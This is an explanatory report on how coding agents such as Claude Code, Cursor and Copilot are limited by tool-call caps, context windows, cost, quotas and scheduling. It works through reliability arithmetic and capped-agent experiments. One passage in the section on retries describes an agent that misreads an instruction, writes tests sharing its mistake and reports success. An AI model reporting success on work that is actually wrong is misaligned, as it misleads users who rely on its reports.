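# Tool-call limits and long context windows in AI coding agents

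## How a coding agent works and what makes it stop

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It can search a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and report back to the user. Examples include Claude Code, a widely used agent from the AI company Anthropic, the code editor Cursor, and GitHub Copilot, which runs inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An agent makes changes directly, receives the results and continues from there, whereas earlier chat assistants returned text that a programmer had to copy into place.

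A language model on its own can only take in and produce text. The program around it, called the harness, does the rest. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness, which gives the model access to files, lets it run commands, checks permissions and runs the loop that links one action to the next. The harness also keeps the history of the work and enforces limits on it.

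How far an agent can go without a person depends heavily on how many actions the harness allows before it stops the agent, and on the size of the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, the units in which models read and write text, usually a word or part of a word. Both limits have risen a great deal since 2023.

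### One bug fix, step by step

A run is all the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic's guide to the agent loop describes a very short run that begins when a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

The harness sends the model this instruction, along with standing directions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool. The model requests a run of the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which contains three failures. The model then requests the faulty code file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. The model next requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and this time all three pass. Finally, the model writes one sentence reporting the fix. Because that response contains no tool request, the harness ends the run.

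A tool call is one request by the model to do something outside itself, and the result it gets back. One model response and the tool calls it contains make up a step, which Anthropic and many researchers call a turn. The bug fix took four steps and five tool calls because two of the responses contained two calls each. A cap of 25 steps therefore allows more work than a cap of 25 tool calls, and the gap widens when a model requests many files in one response. Anthropic's harness can run several read-only calls at the same time, but runs edits and commands one after another so they don't conflict.

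A job that takes five tool calls is small. Anthropic estimates that answering a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three steps, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can take dozens of calls.

Every result stays in the context window. By the fourth step of the bug fix, the model's input holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's instruction, the output of the failing tests, the text of both files, the edit and the output of the passing tests. A large file or a command with long output can add thousands of tokens at once. This record lets the model build on its earlier work, but it also fills the window. It costs money too, because the model has to process the history again at each step, although providers charge less for the part that repeats. Developers can slow the growth with a subagent, a second agent with its own window that does part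 of the work and returns only a summary.

Analysts of usage data often count user turns. A user turn runs from one human input to the next and may contain one step or several hundred. Benchmark designers use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that they predict the model will finish with a stated probability.

### What ends a run and what makes it wait

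A run usually ends as the bug fix did, with a response that contains no tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this happens when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context from the user. That judgement can be wrong, and the basic loop has no independent check on it. For scheduled runs, Anthropic warns that "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the user has to open the run and read it to find out whether the agent did the work. Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference* describes an experimental alternative called Advanced Autopilot, off by default, in which a separate model evaluates after each turn whether the request is complete and guides what happens next.

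A cap is a limit that the harness enforces whether or not the model has finished. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for developers to put Claude Code's loop into their own software, a cap on steps ends the run with an error. A cap of two would have stopped the bug fix before the edit. Because the closing report also counts as a step, a cap of three would have ended the run with an error and no report, even though auth.ts was repaired and its tests passed. The developer can resume the session afterwards with its history intact. Cursor's cap on calls instead paused the run until the user pressed a button.

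Caps on money also end a run, but less exactly. Claude Code gets the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so spending can pass the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop. This excess can be large relative to a small cap. In the blog post *When the Docs Fall Short*, a programmer tested a cap of one cent, and the log showed a cost of about 8.4 cents. The model had produced only 48 tokens of output. Nearly all of the cost came from about 31,800 tokens of input, most of which were presumably the harness's own instructions and tool descriptions. Other harnesses count tokens instead of money. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate stop signals for limits on turns, total tokens and output tokens.

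Subscriptions add a quota on top of any cap on a single run. Anthropic limits how much Claude Code a subscriber can use in a five-hour period. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced a doubling of that quota for most paid plans. If a subscriber has used up the quota and has not turned on extra paid usage, Anthropic rejects further scheduled runs until the period resets.

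Time limits can apply to a single command, a run or a schedule. In VS Code, an experimental setting lets the agent set a maximum duration for a terminal command. When the time is up, the agent stops tracking the command and continues with whatever output exists. Anthropic lists controls for its agent loop that cover steps, cost, depth of reasoning and approval, but not elapsed time, so a developer who wants a run to end after an hour would have to stop the process from outside.

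A full context window used to end the conversation, but now it usually leads to compaction. The harness replaces the earlier history with a shorter version and the run continues, though instructions from early on may be lost. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one exception. If a single file or output is so large that the window refills immediately after each summary, Claude Code stops retrying after a few attempts and shows an error.

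A run pauses when the agent asks a person for permission. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and shell command. Other modes let it take some or all actions without asking. If the person refuses, the run continues. The model receives a rejection message as the result of its tool call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. For unattended work, an option in Anthropic's *CLI reference* makes Claude Code refuse every permission request automatically, so the run never waits for an answer.

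A user can also intervene without being asked. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the current tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the run continues and the model receives the message as soon as its current calls finish.

### Cursor's limit of 25 calls

In 2025 Cursor's agent stopped after 25 tool calls, enough for five fixes the size of the one above. The user then saw an instruction to ask the agent to continue. Users typed "continue" in older versions of the editor and pressed a button from version 0.46 on. Continuing was not free, because each press of "Continue" counted as one request, according to Cursor's documentation page *Tools*.

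Cursor sold subscribers 500 requests a month, and each use of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to the company's explanation quoted in Simon Willison's pricing note, *Cursor*. A subscriber could therefore make at most 12,500 tool calls a month, or 6,250 with Sonnet, and a person had to start each block of 25. That year, GitHub instead counted only the prompts that a user typed into Copilot and did not charge for the tool calls that followed.

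In the forum thread *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, users with long tasks complained that they often reached the limit and had to stay near the screen. One called the number arbitrary and did not want to "babysit" the editor by pressing resume. Others asked for a setting that would continue automatically, and one wondered whether it would take a second Cursor on top of the first to press the button. A more cautious user predicted that somebody would turn on such a setting and then complain that Cursor had charged them and never stopped. That user still thought the setting reasonable for advanced users if it limited the number of repeats.

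In a second thread, *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, one user argued that the pause saved Cursor nothing, because users could buy another 25 calls as soon as the agent stopped, and that subscribers should be free to use their quota as they liked. Another user, with seven months left on a yearly subscription, wanted the limit to be a setting rather than hard-coded.

The users also argued about what the limit was for. Cursor allowed 200 calls in Max mode, a more expensive setting that gave the model more context and let it read up to 750 lines of a file at a time instead of 250. One participant reasoned that the call limit and the larger context went together, because tool results take up room in the context window and can eventually confuse the model with material irrelevant to the current task. Another answered that 25 further calls add the same amount of text whether or not somebody presses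 a button in between. The second participant was right about the amount of text, because a pause removes nothing from the history. A pause helps with a full context window only if the user uses it to check the work or start afresh.

Cost is the better explanation. When a company charges a fixed price per request, it pays for every additional call inside that request. Cursor said that its hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. On 16 June 2025 it changed its $20 Pro plan from a limit on requests to a limit on computing, and subscribers to the new plan got 200 tool calls per run. Team plans and older Pro plans, which Cursor still billed by the request, stayed at 25. A reply in the second thread, apparently from Dan Perks of Cursor, explained that under the new structure, more tool calls use up more of the subscriber's own monthly allowance. The low cap survived only where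 Cursor still charged by the request, which suggests that it had served mainly as a unit of billing.

The new pricing moved the risk to users. Willison noted that many people who were used to losing access after 500 requests ran up substantial bills instead, and Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July.

### How windows of a million tokens became ordinary

Context windows grew by a larger factor than Cursor's cap did. In December 2023, Willison recorded in *20 posts tagged “long-context”* that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro could accept 30,720 tokens. Its successor, Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens for general use and one million in a limited preview. A million tokens is roughly 700,000 words, or seven novels. A month later, Anthropic said its Claude 3 models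 could also accept more than a million tokens, but it offered that only to selected customers and gave everyone else 200,000.

Other developers followed in 2025. In January Alibaba's Qwen team released two models with million-token windows that anyone could download, although the smaller one needed at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory to use the full length. In April OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models, which accept up to 1,047,576 tokens of input. The same month Meta claimed a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout.

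For coding agents, the more important changes were in availability and price. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) announced a public beta that raised the model's window from 200,000 tokens to a million. Anthropic said the larger window could hold a codebase of more than 75,000 lines and let agents keep their context across hundreds of tool calls. At first, only customers who had bought at least $400 of credit could use it. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, the input price doubled from $3 to $6 per million tokens, and the output price rose from $15 to $22.50. Before any discount for repeated text, a single step with 900,000 tokens in the window cost $5.40 for input alone.

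Anthropic dropped the surcharge in March 2026, when it made the million-token window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This surprised Willison, because OpenAI still charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens with GPT-5.4, and Google did the same above 200,000 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, had a window of 1,000,000 tokens, according to the log from the one-cent test.

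The size of a window is the amount of text a model accepts. It doesn't show how well the model uses that text, and accuracy tends to fall as the window fills. Engineers call this context degradation or, more often, context rot. In June 2025, Willison credited the second name to a commenter on Hacker News.

### Default limits in three tools

The defaults now range from 25 model requests to no cap at all.

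| Tool | Default cap on one run | What the user can change | Approval at the start | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | None | Permission mode; the point at which compaction begins | Auto mode: a classifier reviews most actions | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Code, print mode (for scripts) | None | Any cap on steps or on dollars | Depends on the user's settings | Anthropic, November 2026 |
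| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 25 requests | The number of requests; permission level | Default Approvals | Visual Studio Code, August 2026 |
| Cursor | 25 tool calls, then "Continue" (200 in Max mode and on the mid-2025 Pro plan) | Auto-run for commands and edits | Depends on the user's settings | Cursor, September 2025 |

A request in the Copilot row probably means one call to the model, which is one step. If so, Copilot's limit of 25 allows more work than Cursor's limit of 25 did. The users who complained about Cursor pointed out that Copilot already let people set their own limit.

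Claude Code deliberately has no cap by default. A loop without limits suits a well-defined task, but Anthropic warns that it can run for a long time on an open-ended instruction such as "improve this codebase", and recommends setting a budget for agents in production. The flags that cap steps and spending work only in print mode, where a script starts the agent and no one is watching. In an interactive session, Anthropic relies on the permission mode and the user's ability to interrupt the agent.

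Permission modes have become looser. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky actions without asking the user. GitHub (2026) introduced a comparable opt-in mode for Copilot, called Autopilot, as a public preview in the spring. In this mode, agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete. With Claude Code's defaults, a run can therefore continue for as long as the model keeps requesting tools, unless the user steps in, the quota runs out or an action still needs approval.

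### Limits on scheduled runs

An agent can also start without a person. Anthropic introduced routines for Claude Code in April 2026 and has since renamed them scheduled tasks. Each one combines a saved instruction with the code repositories and outside services the agent may use. Anthropic's computers run it on a schedule, after a GitHub event, or when another program sends a message to its web address.

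Anthropic limits how often Claude Code routines can start. At launch, its *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) set daily allowances of 5 runs for Pro subscribers, 15 for Max, and 25 for Team and Enterprise. Hourly limits have since replaced them. A schedule can start a given task at most once an hour, or 24 times a day. Other programs can start runs more often. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* allows each routine 30 starts an hour, including manual starts, and each account 100 starts an hour by other programs. *Claude Code Routines*, one user's public notes on the documentation, reports a separate limit of 100 scheduled runs an hour per account, with any extra runs queued. GitHub events have their own hourly limit, and Anthropic discards any above it.

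The hourly limits offer some protection against faulty automation. Each message to a routine's address starts a new session, and Anthropic provides no way to mark a message as a repeat, so a monitoring system that kept retrying would launch a new agent each time until it reached the limit. The limits do little to restrict total work, because thirty starts an hour allows 720 a day for one routine, and a subscriber's usage quota would probably run out first. They also don't restrict the length of each run.

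Scheduling is also a way around a full context window. A scheduled run normally starts as a new session with a fresh copy of the code, so an hourly task can continue a project indefinitely if each run saves its progress in the repository or somewhere else the next run can find it. These runs usually start in auto mode. If the classifier repeatedly blocks actions, the run stops and waits until someone opens it and responds.

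Claude Code has a second scheduler that runs on the programmer's own machine. The /loop command makes the agent repeat an instruction inside an open session, as often as once a minute. One session can hold up to 50 such tasks. Each recurring task expires after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run.

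## What arithmetic predicts about longer runs

An agent with no tool-call limit and a million-token context window can make hundreds of calls before anything stops it. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a run fills its window, what it costs, and how accurate each step must be for the whole run to succeed. The calculations of size and cost are nearly exact for a given agent, but those of reliability rest on assumptions that coding agents often violate.

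Suppose an agent starts with 15,000 tokens of context, made up of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's instruction. It makes one tool call per step, and each call adds 2,000 tokens, including the model's request and the result.

### Which limit stops the run first

After n calls the window holds 15,000 + 2,000n tokens, which is 65,000 after 25 calls and 415,000 after 200. A 200,000-token window fills at call 93 and a million-token window at call 493.

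Cursor's old cap of 25 calls would therefore stop this agent when a 200,000-token window is only a third full. Each call would have to add 7,400 tokens to fill the window by call 25, which is another reason to doubt that Cursor set the cap to protect the window. With a cap of 200 calls, a 200,000-token window would fill before the run reached the cap, but the run would stop well before a million-token window was full. With no cap, as in Claude Code, the million-token window fills at about call 493, and the harness then has to compact the history.

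The context window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, so the space for input is a little smaller than the advertised window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model but a maximum input of 922,000. The example agent would reach that maximum at about call 454.

Real calls vary widely in size. The company exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, sampled 250 of its users' conversations and reported in *Expensively quadratic* that the median call added about 285 new input tokens and produced about 100 output tokens. At that rate the example agent could make about 480 calls in a 200,000-token window, although an occasional very large file, which the median doesn't reflect, would reduce that number. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson assumed much heavier use, in which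 a session starts at 60,000 tokens and grows by 5,500 per call. That session would fill a 200,000-token window on its 26th call, almost exactly when Cursor's cap would have stopped it.

### What re-reading the history costs

Because the model processes the whole history again at each step, the example agent's first call takes in 15,000 tokens, its second 17,000, its third 19,000 and its 200th 413,000. Over n calls the starting context accounts for 15,000n tokens. The additions account for 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), which equals 1,000n(n − 1). The total is

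15,000n + 1,000n(n − 1).

This gives 975,000 input tokens for 25 calls and 42.8 million for 200 calls. Eight times as many calls need 44 times as much input because the second term grows with the square of n.

Prompt caching reduces the bill. A provider can store the intermediate results of processing a request. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and computes only the part that follows. This works well for agents because each request is the previous one with new text added at the end.

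The match has to be exact from the first token onwards. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, writes that changes such as switching models or altering the available tools mid-conversation can break the match in Codex, the company's coding agent. In one early bug, Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, so the model had to reprocess text it had already processed. To preserve the match when the working directory or approval mode changes, Codex adds a new message at the end of the history instead of editing earlier ones.

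If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for re-read tokens, a 25-call run that reads 63,000 new tokens and re-reads 912,000 costs as much as about 154,000 full-price tokens. A 200-call run that reads 413,000 new tokens and re-reads 42.4 million costs as much as about 4.65 million. Caching saves 84% on the short run and 89% on the long one, but the long run still costs 30 times as much as the short one. Bolin notes that caching makes the computation grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The customer's bill still grows with the square, because the provider charges for every re-read token on every call.

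Re-reading old text soon makes up most of the input cost. The example agent has spent more on old text than on new from the 17th call on, and by the 200th call re-reading accounts for 91% of its input cost. exe.dev found a similar pattern in a real session that added a feature to a program. Cached text accounted for half of the cost by the time the history reached 27,500 tokens, and for 87% of the final $12.93.

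Cost therefore depends on the number of calls as well as the amount of text. If the example agent did the same kind of work in 180 calls instead of 200, it would save about 18%. Some harnesses do not return a large file all at once, which exe.dev considers a mistake because the agent will read the whole file anyway. With 200,000 tokens already in the window, reading a 10,000-token file in five calls instead of one adds at least the cost of 80,000 full-price tokens, eight times the cost of the file itself.

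Waiting can also add to the cost, because providers delete cached text after a while. exe.dev saw conversations in which the cache expired before the user replied, and storing the history again incurred another charge. If the user answers a permission request after the cache expires, the provider charges the example agent's user full price for 65,000 tokens after 25 calls, or 415,000 after 200.

A shorter history costs less. Eight separate runs of 25 calls add up to 1.23 million full-price equivalents, about a quarter of the cost of one run of 200. A run of 200 calls would cost about 2.4 million with a 200,000-token window and compaction that cut the history to 15,000 tokens each time. A larger window lets the agent keep more of its history, but the customer then pays for that history on every call.

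### What providers charge now

In October 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for re-read text on all its models, but that rate is no longer universal. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 31 August, still lists that rate for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but a fortieth for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives a fortieth for that newer model. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from October 2026, lists a tenth for GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

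Both companies also charge 25% more than the normal input price to store new text in the cache. Anthropic charges double the normal price to keep the text there for an hour instead of five minutes. The table applies these prices to the example agent, with five-minute storage for the Claude models. It excludes output costs and assumes Fable 5.2 carries the same 25% charge as Anthropic's other models.

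| Model | New text, per million tokens | Re-read text, per million tokens | Input cost of 25 calls | Input cost of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $0.34 | $9.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $0.85 | $23.77 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $0.81 | $12.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 (doubles above 272,000 tokens) | $1.00 (doubles above 272,000 tokens) | $1.70 | $73.54 |

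For long runs, the price of re-read text matters more than the price of new text. New text costs more with Fable 5.2 than with Opus 5, but a 200-call run costs about half as much. GPT-6 Astra becomes expensive partly because OpenAI doubles the input price of the whole request once it exceeds 272,000 tokens. The example agent passes that threshold at call 130, and the surcharge adds $26. Alderson found a similar reversal with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost slightly less than Opus 5 over 20 calls but 70% more over 100.

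Output has little effect on the total cost. If the model writes 300 of the 2,000 tokens that each call adds, 200 calls produce 60,000 output tokens, which cost $1.50 with Opus 5 and $2.40 with Fable 5.2.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, errors are independent, and any unrepaired error ruins the result. If the agent repairs none of its errors, the chance that a run of n steps succeeds is 0.99^n, which is 78% for 25 steps and 13% for 200. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.1% per step, and a 200-step run succeeds 82% of the time.

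| Share of errors repaired | 25 steps | 200 steps | 493 steps (a full million-token window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13% | 1% |
| Half | 88% | 37% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 82% | 61% |
| 99 in 100 | over 99% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that has to stop after 25 steps can never finish a job that needs 200 correct steps, so the 13% figure is not an argument for a low cap.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task can be before success becomes unlikely. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

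H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, the length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model do tasks ten times as long, but a test made of single steps would show only a small gain on a nearly solved benchmark. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

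The researchers asked leading models of 2025 to look up and add a long list of numbers in a single response, and recorded the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. That was 2,176 additions for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per addition.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the calculation, and their experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant.

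### Ord's half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used tests in which the research organisation METR timed people on software tasks and then measured how often AI agents completed them. He proposed that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next moment, just as a radioactive atom is always equally likely to decay. In survival analysis, this is called a constant hazard rate. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

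Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. It would be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks, succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% on tasks of 15 minutes, which is fairly close to the prediction.

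Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of subtasks, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. A constant hazard rate also implies that the agent is bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Task length in the model is the time a person would need, which does not convert directly into tool calls. The model compares longer tasks with shorter ones and does not predict what happens when a developer raises the tool-call cap on the same task.

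Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the hazard rate falls during a task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time if its hazard rate were constant, but about 9% of the time with the typical curve that Ord now accepts. On tasks of seven or eight minutes, it would succeed 82% of the time with the new curve, compared with 92% at a constant hazard rate.

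The error rate per step can fall over longer runs even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent makes a lasting error in 0.1% of steps on half of all tasks and in 3% of steps on the other half, and that these rates stay constant throughout each task. Overall, it completes 72% of tasks that take 25 steps. Someone who assumed a single constant rate for all tasks would predict 7% success at 200 steps, but the true figure is 41%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks.

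Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that it is a general problem. Curves of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task, however precisely researchers measure them. This matters for planning a long run because an average success rate can conceal some jobs that an agent will almost certainly finish and others that it will almost certainly fail.

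### When earlier errors lead to later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. At each step the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

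The five largest of the seven models got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 steps, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 steps to reach that point. The first addition may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

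The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start, so context length accounted for some of their loss of accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at step 100 with a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to continue the pattern in its context, including a pattern of mistakes.

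Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. At step 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Removing old answers from the history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their work helped only partly. Current coding agents generally use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less than this experiment suggests. However, the researchers also found it in agents on more realistic tasks, such as online shopping.

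Self-conditioning matters mainly when an agent can recover from its errors. In the simple formula, the first lasting error ruins the run, so later errors make no difference. But an agent that can repair its work has to do so with the mistake still in its context, which may make another mistake more likely.

### Repair, retries and errors that nobody notices

In the running-total experiment, models had no outside way to discover a mistake. A coding agent can discover mistakes through compilers, tests and error messages, and a failed test is an ordinary part of its work. This feedback can reverse the prediction about longer runs.

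Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, that one attempt at a bug fix takes 25 steps, and that the tests always reveal a failure. Each attempt then succeeds 78% of the time. A cap of 25 steps allows one attempt, while a cap of 50 allows two and raises the success rate to 95%. A cap of 200 allows eight, and if the attempts were independent, all eight would fail only about once in 170,000 runs. At the same error rate, a job that needs 200 correct steps in a row would succeed only 13% of the time.

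But repeated attempts are seldom independent. An agent that misunderstands a library once will often misunderstand it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. If all the failures in the bug-fix example came from bugs the model couldn't fix, seven more attempts would increase the cost and leave the success rate at 78%.

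Retries only help with errors that the agent notices. An agent that misreads the user's instruction may write incorrect code and tests that share the same mistake. The tests pass and the agent reports success, so a higher cap on tool calls makes no difference. The chance of such an error need not grow with the number of steps, because the agent may make it at the beginning, but a longer run leaves more work to undo.

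A person can catch some of these errors by checking the work at intervals. Suppose a person divides a 200-step job into eight blocks of 25 steps, checks each block, and has the agent repeat any that fail. At 78% success per block, the agent runs about ten blocks on average, including repeats. If each block starts with a fresh context of 15,000 tokens and re-read text is billed at a tenth of the full price, the total input costs the equivalent of about 1.6 million full-price tokens. Repeating an uninterrupted 200-step run until one succeeded would cost the equivalent of about 35 million.

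This comparison favours frequent checks too strongly. It assumes that the work divides cleanly and that the person catches every error, and it leaves out the person's time. It also depends heavily on the error rate. If lasting errors occur in only 0.1% of steps, the uninterrupted run costs about 5.7 million per success, and the person checks the work only once, at the end.

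## Experiments that cap an agent's steps or tokens

The calculations above assume error rates and repair rates. To measure how a cap affects a real agent, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks under different limits. Much of the published evidence instead compares runs that turned out long with ones that turned out short, which mixes the effect of using more steps or tokens with the effect of task difficulty.

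### A trial with a placebo

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) studied separately how a token cap affects a coding agent and whether telling the agent about the cap helps. They did 5,835 runs with two open models, mostly Qwen3-Coder-30B.

The harness sent the model a short faulty program, the model replied with a complete corrected version, and the harness reported only how many hidden tests that version passed. The model could try up to ten times. The agent was very simple and had no tools for opening files or running commands, so each step was an attempt at the whole repair. The main experiment used 136 faulty Python functions from the HumanEvalFix benchmark, with four runs per function in each condition.

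The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, twice what the researchers allowed for a single attempt. The five conditions differed in whether the harness enforced this cap and in which extra sentence, if any, the model's instructions included. When enforcing the cap, the harness ended a run if the next attempt might exceed it.

| Condition | Enforced cap | Extra sentence | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
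|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | No | The budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap with placebo | Yes | An unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced cap | Yes | The budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The silent cap reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points and the tokens per solved task by a factor of nearly twelve.

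The placebo sentence told the model only that its task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The researchers included it because any change to a model's instructions can change its behaviour. Compared with the silent cap, the placebo raised success by 7.2 points and announcing the budget raised it by 4.4. Without the placebo, the researchers would have concluded that agents do better when they know their budget. Announcing the budget lowered success by 2.8 points compared with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. At a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the difference was 4.2 points.

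Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown after every attempt, which gave 58.0%, compared with 58.7% for a neutral message in the same place. Three other wordings of the budget sentence did no better. It is unclear why an unrelated sentence helped. That sentence mentioned an evaluation, which may have affected the model, and the researchers tested only one placebo wording.

### What the cap cut off

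Under the silent cap, 253 of 544 runs ran out of tokens, and no other runs failed. Without the cap, 144 runs failed, and 136 runs reached a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens that was hidden from the model. Most of the baseline's tokens therefore probably went to runs that never succeeded, and cutting those runs short produced much of the reduction in token use.

The baseline solved the task in 109 more runs than the silent cap did and used about 5.1 million more tokens. That is roughly 47,000 tokens for each additional success, 40 times the average under the cap. At $5 per million tokens, each additional success would cost about 24 cents, much less than a few minutes of a programmer's time, so the extra successes may still have been worth the money.

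A smaller test used three caps on 18 short programs from another benchmark, QuixBugs. The agent solved 63.0% with a cap meant for one attempt, 70.8% with a cap for two and 82.4% with a cap for four. If the attempts were independent, two would solve 86% and four 98%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from repeated failures on the same programs. Re-reading also makes later attempts use more of the cap, so a cap meant for four attempts often allows fewer.

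The same problem affected the main test. The harness reserved 512 tokens for each answer, so under the medium cap the model got a second attempt only if its first had used fewer than about 510 tokens. The average run under the silent cap used 630. This may explain why the model did no worse under the tighter cap, solving 57.4% of tasks at 1,000 tokens and 53.5% at 1,532. Nabi and colleagues write that success rose with the size of the cap on both sets of tasks, but on the larger set only removing the cap clearly improved results.

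The researchers tested small repairs by models they had compressed to run on ordinary processors. The second model, with four billion parameters, solved 11.1% of tasks without a cap and none with one. The researchers had planned to test a leading model on problems from full repositories but had no budget for it. The 20-point loss therefore doesn't predict what a cap of 200 calls would do to Claude Code. The placebo result also casts doubt on any experiment that tests an added sentence only against the same prompt without it.

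### Limits applied after the run

A method that takes less computation is to let the agent finish and then count how many of its successes would have fitted within a limit. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 tasks based on the work of a large payments company. The agent must find the relevant rules among 789 documents, ask a simulated customer for facts and approvals, and carry out the request with 601 business tools. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal without breaking a rule on the way, for example by letting an account fall below a required reserve.

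With no cap on calls, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 65 of 150 runs. Reference solutions to the same tasks took 112 calls on average. If each run had been capped at twice the number of calls in its reference solution, 40 runs would have succeeded. A cap of 1.5 times that number would have left 10 successes, and a cap of 1.2 times only one. The reference solutions show that the tasks are possible, but they are not the shortest solutions.

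Applying a limit afterwards can't show how the agent would have behaved under a real one. An agent that knew about the limit might have read fewer documents or acted sooner. Some of the 25 lost successes might then have fitted within the limit, while some of the other 40 runs might have failed because the agent hurried. The method also can't add successes, because it only removes runs from the original 65.

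However, it should give a good estimate of the effect of a cap the agent doesn't know about, since the agent behaves the same way until the harness stops it. The placebo trial used this kind of silent cap. Announcing that cap changed little, so the two methods may give similar results for very simple agents. An agent with more choice about how to use its calls might respond differently.

The same benchmark shows how weakly the number of calls is related to success.

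| Model | Tool calls per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 118 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 129 | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 168 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 187 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 191 | 43.3% |
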